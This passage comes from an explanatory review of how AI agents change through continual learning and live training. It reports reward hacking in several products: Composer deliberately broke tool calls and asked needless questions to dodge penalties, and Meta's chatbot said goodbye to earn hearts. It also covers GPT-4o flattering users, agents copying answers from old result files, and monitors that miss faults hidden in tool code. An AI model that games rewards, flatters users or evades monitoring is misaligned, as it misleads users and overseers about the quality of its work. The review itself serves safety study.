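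| Test of the fragile model | Before the step | After a step on the same 32 examples | After a step on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 54.9% | 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Private facts revealed | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The unmodified Llama model hardly changed on any of these tests, whichever data it was trained on. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility is common in standard training, though they think milder forms may arise after many harmless updates. The theorem is most worrying for a developer who builds on a model from a supplier they don't trust. The fragile models in the experiment didn't match the originals exactly, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. But a dishonest supplier could train such a model to pass any benchmark known in advance.

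A developer can get around the theorem by inspecting the weights, or by applying the update and testing again. But the result of the second test may not hold after the next update.

The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that learns only through notes. A new note makes the model's input longer but doesn't change the model, so a tester can add any note to the prompt and see what happens. There are far too many possible notes to try them all, though.

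### Safety after ordinary work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several agents before and after they learned from ordinary tasks. One, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on real software bugs for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B followed to write code, using the agent's results on standard programming problems as a guide.

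| What the learning changed | Requests refused, before | Requests refused, after | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Order of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The first agent's refusals fell by 45 points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, so it often stopped refusing without producing working harmful code. The second agent had learned to write three answers and choose among them. It tended to pick the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed messages about doing so.

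In both experiments the agents learned from harmless work, so the results are better evidence about normal use than most of those below. The cause of the first result is less clear, because Shao and colleagues compared the agent with a version that had no strategies in its prompt. Any long text about coding might have caused some of the drop. The agent also seems to have followed its notes as instructions. When the prompt described them as reference material and told the agent to decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%.

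Changes to the weights had similar effects. Models that trained on tasks they had invented themselves became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two of these models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that their safety declined gradually. In another model with 7 billion weights, additional safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. An agent that practised using a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites that it had avoided before.

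### A sudden change at round 60

Safety declined gradually in the models that trained themselves, but it can also drop suddenly. In a simulation much like the refund example, Shao and colleagues had an agent serve customers for 100 rounds while it stored past cases and the ratings they received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten separate queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 50, but by round 60 it was much less safe. Shao and colleagues found in the logs that, between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

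Five checks in a row would therefore have given the developer no warning. The evidence for such a sharp change is weak, since each check used only ten queries and the logs cover a single history. But the mechanism is plausible, because one highly rated case can serve as a precedent for every similar later request.

To test how strongly agents follow such precedents, the researchers also wrote 40 histories by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a shortcut had earned good ratings, but the next case called for something else. In one, a medical assistant whose reassuring replies had pleased earlier patients told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in about 72% of cases on average. Without the histories, none of them did so. Telling the models to treat their memories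 as reference material reduced the rate to about 51%. The researchers designed these histories to tempt the agent, so the percentages are of little use for estimating how often real customers would create similar histories.

### When breaking the rules pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes environments that reward an agent for abandoning a habit it learned before release. In one, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights to use a code tool for difficult mathematics. They then let it solve up to five easy problems before testing it on hard ones, with earlier results in its prompt. Each attempt subtracted 0.7 units from the reward with the tool and 0.2 without it. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

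On an easy problem that the model can solve with or without the tool, skipping the tool raises the profit from 0.5 to 1.0. On a hard problem, the tool is worth its extra cost if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5/5). A sensible learner would therefore skip the tool only on easy problems.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, with no history | Tool use after five easy problems | Accuracy with no history | Accuracy after five easy problems |
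|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The two specially trained models started out more accurate than the original and ended up slightly less accurate. A test before release would have shown the benefit of the training but not how quickly it faded. Accuracy also fluctuated. The model trained on preferred answers scored 43.3% after two easy problems and 52.2% after three, so the evidence for a single tipping point is weak, though the decline in tool use is clearer.

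In a second environment, eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The other agents' capital stayed the same. Training had made the agents reluctant to collude. When success required only two or four colluders, collusion spread over three rounds as agents saw that it was profitable. When six or eight were needed, the early attempts failed and collusion often died out almost completely.

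The effects of training before release can also last. In a bargaining game, Han and colleagues assigned some agents to push a price up and others to push it down. Agents trained to stick to their role kept doing so over six rounds, while untrained agents and GPT-4.1-mini broke their role more and more often.

### The same agent without learning

An agent that fails a safety test after learning might also have failed it without learning, so *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran each learning agent alongside a copy that couldn't update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, appointments, bank records and health data. Each of the 48 sequences had five tasks to learn from, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. In any one run, an agent could change only one of three things: its instructions,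 its handling of memory, or its tools and skills.

The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the copies failed none. Neither figure estimates the failure rate on unselected tests, because the researchers kept tests that the copy had passed, and a program then revised each one up to five times to find a version that only the learning agent would fail. This selection largely explains why the copies failed none.

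The counts that include every version of a test the program tried are more informative. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the copies failed 833 (24.3%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242, so learning may also have prevented some failures. Even the difference of 8 percentage points in failure rates probably overstates the effect of learning in normal use, because the program was searching for tests that would make the learning agent fail. But the learning agents were more useful, completing 47.2% of the final test tasks compared with 35.7% for the copies.

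Agents that changed their tools and skills failed on 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read the agent's reasoning before the agent answered. For Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well when the fault was in a tool's code, since the agent could call the tool without any suspicious reasoning.

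### Harmless memories that change decisions

A true and harmless memory can still cause an agent to make a bad decision. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. An agent that remembers this may choose the "quick" validation setting instead of the "comprehensive" one when asked to merge a large product catalogue.

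The researchers wrote 105 scenarios of this kind for professional tasks, with memories that suggested traits such as impatience, thrift or tolerance of risk. They measured the share of critical settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it did without memories. Across eight models, this share was 38–83% with these memories and 5–12% with neutral ones.

These are worst-case figures, because a language model had revised the scenarios in up to four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues state that their benchmark measures susceptibility, not how common the problem is. Some of the effect came from words shared by the memories and the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the difference between biased and neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18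 points for GPT-5.4.

An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as having settings that could be affected. Dabas and colleagues tested 50 of the flagged tools and 50 of the others, and produced the effect in 42 of the flagged tools but only 3 of the others. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced how often it chose worse settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where the personal and professional contexts were clearly separate. On harder cases, it also discarded 39% of the memories that the agent needed.

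### Sampling possible histories

None of these experiments measured how often agents become less safe in normal use. That would require following many agents through typical histories, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. They consider it infeasible to fully test a general-purpose agent after every update if it changes often and separately for each user. Instead, before release, developers would test how a sample of copies develops and use the results to forecast how deployed agents will change.

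The copies would learn in a sandbox, a closed environment where they go through many sessions. Testers could script the sessions, simulate customers who react to the agent, or let the agent choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the sandbox would pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies, such as how well it plans or how often it refuses. The pause keeps the copies from learning from the tests, which could teach them to pass without becoming safer, a danger that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also raises. Because the sandbox applies real updates before each test, the theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* doesn't rule out finding failures that appear after those updates.

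Each history would also provide data for training a monitor to predict the agent's later behavior from its current state and next interactions. In the refund simulation, a good monitor would have raised an alarm when the unreasonable refund received its high rating, before the agent applied the lesson to other customers.

A sandbox can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose one in 1,000 typical histories leads the shop's agent to refund everyone. A sample of 100 histories would include none of these about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). But if 100,000 customers each had their own agent, about 100 agents would develop the fault. This calculation assumes that the simulated customers behave like real ones and that the agent behaves normally in the sandbox. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

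They also discuss two deeper obstacles, both familiar from the mathematics of systems that change over time:

- *Sensitivity to small differences.* In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the difference between two agents doubles every ten updates. A difference of 0.1% then exceeds 100% after 100 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 updates.
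- *Several stable patterns.* An agent's behaviour may settle into one of several patterns that reinforce themselves. For example, a note in favour of refunds leads to more refunds, and the happy customers give the agent reasons to write more such notes. If every sandbox history ends in a harmless pattern, a harmful one may still exist that none of them reached.

One example is enough to show that an agent has one of these problems, but no number of sandbox histories can prove that it doesn't. Pacchiardi and colleagues present no experiments of their own and leave open how serious the obstacles are for real agents. They recommend trying the method on current agents to find out.

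They also suggest designing agents to be easier to predict. Developers could choose update rules that make differences shrink over time, limit how much experience an agent accumulates, or pause and reverse learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. The Oxford essay proposes limiting how far an agent may move from the tested version and testing it again whenever it exceeds that limit. The choice of measure would be critical, because an average would barely reflect the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' model gave to 2% of users.

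### Changing goals and readable updates

The tests so far concern behaviour. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani, Arike and colleagues worry that an agent's goals could change too. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this might happen.

Developers can choose a model's training material before release, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare such an agent to a salesperson who becomes more manipulative over the years. They also cite the homework assistant in *OpenClaw-RL*, which learned to make its answers look less AI-written.

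Second, an agent may reflect on its goals and save the conclusions. For example, an agent instructed to be both helpful and honest may meet a case where it can't be both. It might resolve the conflict by adopting a broader principle, much as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. Once saved, that principle can improve or worsen how the agent handles every later case.

Third, agents that share a memory could pass goals to one another. A goal that involves influencing other agents would be especially likely to spread, because an agent with that goal has a reason to write it into the shared memory.

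The second of these is the most speculative, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers disagree with them. An agent might reflect only on its methods, or its initial training might be good enough that its goals stay the same after it reflects on them. The before-and-after experiments don't settle the question because they measured actions, and an agent that follows the precedents in its prompt could produce the same results without any change in its goals.

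The post also argues that tests before release are unlikely to reproduce the memory of an agent that has worked for months. Testers could generate a memory of the same size, but they would struggle to recreate the long chains of cause and effect that form on the job.

For these reasons, the series argues for bounded and readable updates. An update process is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the tested version. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post, favors a design that keeps memories in ordinary language. The agent must write each memory through an explicit tool call, and people can edit or remove it. A filter could then check what the agent kept as well as what it was shown. Subramani and colleagues expect an early choice of text to last, because developers would build their tools around readable memories and use the memories to find faults,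 which would make switching difficult.

They also see drawbacks. Text files are easier to copy than weights, so an agent that tried to replicate itself would have less to move. Text may also not be enough for the most ambitious work. The series cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI couldn't invent whole new fields of knowledge, each building on the last, without changing its weights. If he is right, companies might use agents with unbounded weight updates internally and sell only frozen or bounded versions.

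The experiments suggest that being able to read what an agent has stored offers limited protection by itself. A reviewer would probably approve a strategy for fixing bugs or a note about skimming novels, because the danger comes from how the model applies it to an unrelated task. Being able to delete everything the agent has stored is a more dependable safeguard. If the weights and the rest of the harness haven't changed, this restores exactly the version that passed the test. Continued learning can also help with safety by letting developers correct a fault soon after it appears instead of waiting for the next release.

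### Approval of planned changes

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against such feedback loops. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A change made through continued learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for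 AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which, according to the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Both the European and American rules suit a developer who knows what will change, such as one who plans to retrain a diagnostic model on newer scans. They are harder to apply to an agent that writes different notes for every customer, because nobody can list those notes beforehand. A plan for such an agent could at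 most limit what the notes may change and specify the tests that each new version must pass.

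## Reports from products trained on their users' reactions

Several companies already update a model's weights based on user reactions, such as deleting a suggestion or clicking a thumbs-up. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves.

### Tab and the option of doing nothing

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first used live training for a small model called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version:

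- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Tab therefore earns the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

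Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step, which kept the data on-policy. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

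### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its main reinforcement learning takes place before release, in simulated coding sessions. Live training then repeats five steps:

1. Cursor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Its software converts these responses into rewards.
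3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and its users supply the data for the next cycle.

In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts, but with a real user the model gets only one attempt. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, adds that live training can't build a model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad model and give it feedback.

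One of the tests in step 4 is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the Cursor engineers' own work. A five-hour cycle allows more than 30 releases a week, so Cursor may use the same test to decide on many releases in a row. A test reused this way gradually stops being an independent check (see the section on theory). Cursor regularly updates the tasks, which should slow this down.

These accounts date from early 2026. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok among its models but not Composer, so the loop may have changed since.

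### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Jackson and colleagues report two exploits that Composer learned. Both gave Composer the equivalent of the zero that Tab receives when it makes no suggestion, in situations where users wanted Composer to act.

In the first exploit, Composer began to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call avoided the penalty for failure. For example, if a success scores +1 and a failure −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call receives no score.

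Training made failed honest attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, other actions became more likely, including broken calls, even though those calls were discarded and had no direct effect on the weights. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. With the numbers above, a broken call would now score −1, and the honest attempt would again be the better choice.

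In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid lowering its score with a bad edit by not writing the code. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk or the new rule.

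The technical report lists separate tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests and how it handles questions that call for no edit. An agent that asks too many questions could do well on both.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor also ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product, and reported three improvements to Composer 1.5. Each of them could also come about without better code:

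| Measure | Change | Another way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% | The agent avoids risky edits, or nobody checks them |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | The user gives up without complaining |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | The agent does less work |

Suppose an agent edits code for each of 100 requests, and 80 of the edits survive. If it instead asks questions about the 20 riskiest requests and edits code for the rest, 72 of its 80 edits might survive. The survival rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer useful edits.

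Jackson and colleagues don't list the signals in the reward, but surviving edits and dissatisfied messages are probably similar to those signals. If so, the test shows that training raised the proxy score among real users, but it provides little evidence of true success. Expert review of randomly chosen edits would be a more independent measure, as would a count of edits that needed repair a month later. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

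### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete experiment, in which Meta trained its chatbot to earn the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so Meta first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. It then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of the three. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

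| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. For every 100,000 replies, this version received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and wrote about 2,080 more replies with "bye". Both heart-trained versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions.

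A check before training had not revealed this. Across ten earlier models, predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But Meta hadn't trained any of those models to earn hearts, so the check covered only ordinary behaviour. This is the weakness the theory section describes, in which a proxy tracks success well until an agent starts to optimise it.

The 9.7% gain has a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many. The 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance. Han and colleagues prefer the middle version as a compromise, and suggest that future training reward hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

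### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Like Composer, the update had learned from users' reactions, but OpenAI trained and released each ChatGPT update separately rather than in a continuous loop.

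OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main reward scores the honest reply 0.2 points higher, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.5 points ahead. If the ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still scores 0.05 points higher overall. If their weight rises to 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.05 points higher.

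The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on trials by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | Not part of the release process |

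OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called the release the wrong decision. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that these users were also more likely to come back to the new version every day.

That detail casts doubt on OpenAI's first remedy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the release, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Daily return is a slower measure than a thumbs-up, but it was also higher for the flattering version.

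OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the model's instructions, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. The restored version also had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

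### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI found that a reward it had designed itself had led its models to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training the models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose and which was meant to be playful.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to include them. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

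The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. Replies in the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words.

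The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as mentions of creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them, from a lower level. One likely reason is that OpenAI uses some of a model's answers as examples for later supervised training, so a rewarded answer that mentioned a goblin could teach a model to mention creatures even without the Nerdy instructions.

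In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so a fault that spreads through training data can outlast the reward that caused it. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning these creatures to its coding agent Codex.

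### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but harder for a model to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live training, users trying to get work done will object, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want.

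In the GPT-4o case, vocal users exposed the fault within days of the full release, but the new version had done better in the ratings and the A/B test. An automatic loop that kept whatever users rated highest would probably have kept the flattery. People at OpenAI had to listen to the complaints and overrule the score before the flattery was treated as a bug.

The exploits Cursor reported also only partly fit the claim. Users who asked for an edit and got a needless question were presumably annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect this, and staff found the problem through monitoring. Developers can monitor simulated training the same way. Cursor found reward hacking in the simulated tasks used for Composer 2.5, where the model had to rebuild features deleted from existing software. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache.

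Real users are therefore a good defence against faults that they notice, dislike and report in a form the company counts. A programmer will soon complain about code that crashes but may keep code with a hidden security flaw for years, and a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to report it. If a fault affects only a few people, their complaints may barely change the average, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model gave harmful advice to just 2% of its simulated users.

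The people a product harms may even raise its score. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe users who came back every day for many hours. Such users would count as successes on a measure of daily return. The cases don't show that the April update or the training on ratings caused any of the crises.

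### Edits, sales and waiting times

Some newer systems learn from actions that take more effort than a thumbs-up. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on what programmers eventually wrote. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the software saves whatever is now written between the two parts. A second model shortens this to what the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and the completion model learns to produce it.

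This gives the model a correction instead of a score, so it can't be rewarded for making no suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of the rise may come from the shortening, which was meant to produce suggestions that a programmer can check in seconds. The method also assumes that the code a programmer leaves behind is right.

Waiting time can also serve as a signal. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a bug detector for the code editor Windsurf in *Introducing SWE-Check*. They measured how long coworkers waited for an early version before switching to something else, and used the results to penalise slow answers. If 30% of people had switched away by a certain time, an answer that takes that long loses roughly 0.3 points. Training for accuracy and speed together from the start tended to make the model fast but shallow, and it missed real bugs. They got a better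 model by training for accuracy first and adding the speed penalty later.

Other companies train their products on business results. *SalesLoop* (July 2026) reports a 160-day A/B test of a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from which of them buy. Staff who used the system sold 4.7% more in one province (p = 0.047) and 8.7% more in another (p = 0.002) than staff who didn't. Sales are a much more direct measure of the company's goal than heart reactions are of a good conversation, but they don't show whether customers were satisfied with their purchases.

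In *A/B Agent* (August 2026), an agent revises the strategies of a recommendation system and tests them on 10% of live traffic, with a control group of the same size. After one two-day test, four of nine measures improved by more than their margin of error, while the other five showed no clear change. Two days are enough to detect a change in clicks but not to find out whether users tire of the new recommendations. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system that can reject a change if certain protected measures drop, even if the main measure improves.

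Different kinds of user reaction can also supplement each other. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on shoppers' behaviour improved an agent's recommendations, and training on the criticism they wrote in conversation made it better at resolving their concerns.

### What the companies leave out

These accounts show that reward hacking happens in widely used products, and that ordinary design choices, such as how to treat an invalid example, can cause it. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Jackson and colleagues don't report what share of Composer's tool calls were deliberately broken. OpenAI reports how much mentions of goblins rose but not the original rate, so a reader can't tell whether they appeared in one reply in a hundred or one in a million.

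Most of the explanations also lack a control. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same GPT-4o update trained without the user ratings, and it describes its account of their role as an early assessment. Cursor doesn't compare its live training with the same amount of extra training in simulation, so its results can't show how much the real users contributed.

Companies can report only the failures they find, and they choose which of those to publish. Both of Cursor's exploits left visible traces in its data, and the flattery and the goblins had attracted public attention before OpenAI wrote about them. An exploit that pleases users and leaves no trace would be missing from these reports.

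Company accounts can leave out information that outside reporting reveals. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy before the April release, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. Even Meta's paper, the most complete of the company accounts, omits the numbers from its chart of predicted and actual heart rates.

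## Case reports: when a model judge decides which changes are kept

Learning from user reactions takes many users. A company that reviews only a few hundred contracts, or that wants to improve an agent before anyone uses it, may have a language model grade the agent's work instead. If the company also uses those grades to choose which version of the agent to keep, grading mistakes can build up from one version to the next.

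### A loop from a published guide

Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Agents*, give a worked example of such a loop, a joint project of OpenAI and the consultancy Bain. Their agent summarises sections of a technical document about a new drug. Its first prompt asks for a summary and nothing more. The loop then repeats these steps:

1. The agent summarises a section.
2. Four graders score the summary from 0 to 1. Three are formulas, which measure how many of the section's chemical names appear in the summary, how close it is to 100 words, and how similar it is to the original. The fourth is a language model that judges how well the summary preserves the technical facts.
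3. If at least three graders pass the summary, or the average score reaches 0.85, the loop moves on to the next section.
4. Otherwise, a second model reads the prompt, the summary and the graders' complaints, and rewrites the prompt. The agent gets up to three attempts per section.
5. At the end, the loop keeps the prompt with the highest total score.

In the sample run, which covers five sections, the winning prompt is version 5. It forbids the summariser to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and requires output identical to the source in content and structure.

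The scoring makes copying a sensible strategy. A word-for-word copy of a section gets full marks for chemical names and similarity, and probably from the judge. It fails only on length, so it passes three of the four graders. For a section of 220 words or more, the length score is 0 and the total is 3.000, the same as the total for the last section in the sample run. The guide doesn't print that section's summary, so the match is only suggestive. The rewriting model's instructions also favored copying, since they asked for a prompt that preserved everything without paraphrase.

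Another flaw is that the loop compares versions by total score, which favours the version it used most often. Version 5 has a total of 9.63 from three sections and the original prompt has 3.22 from one, but their average scores are almost the same (0.802 and 0.805). Kwatra and colleagues describe the example as simplified, warn that this kind of loop can overfit to its graders, and recommend that a person approve new prompts. They also try GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method described earlier, and credit its better prompt partly to validation on separate data. In the published code, however, the validation cases are also in the training set.

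### Ten test suites

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports what went wrong during several months of running such loops on real work. Wahi also wrote the comparison of weights, selection and text in the section on theory, but this paper is a field report. It draws on ten test suites. Nine cover contract and compliance review, with 9 to 100 cases each, and the tenth rates the quality of code in 54 software directories. Wahi counts eleven failure modes, though the list has twelve entries, and sorts them into four classes:

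| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | A program leaked memory until it crashed. The judge scored its robustness 4 out of 5, and a human expert scored it 1. |
| Faults in the scoring software | An agent returned correct findings as a list instead of the expected format, and the scoring script crashed. |
| Wrong reference labels | An import error marked a faulty contract as compliant, so the agent's correct objection counted as a mistake. |
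| Reward hacking | Agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, against 68.1% without access to the files. |

In the loop, the optimiser (the model that rewrites the prompt) tried to fix the supposed mistake by deleting the agent's rules about tax clauses. The score went up, but the agent stopped detecting a real defect. In an ordinary test, the wrong label would only have lowered the agent's score by one point.

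### The deleted rubric

In an early version of the code-quality loop, the optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's scores closer to the reference scores. The loop measured progress by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score ŷ and the reference score y over N directories:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|.

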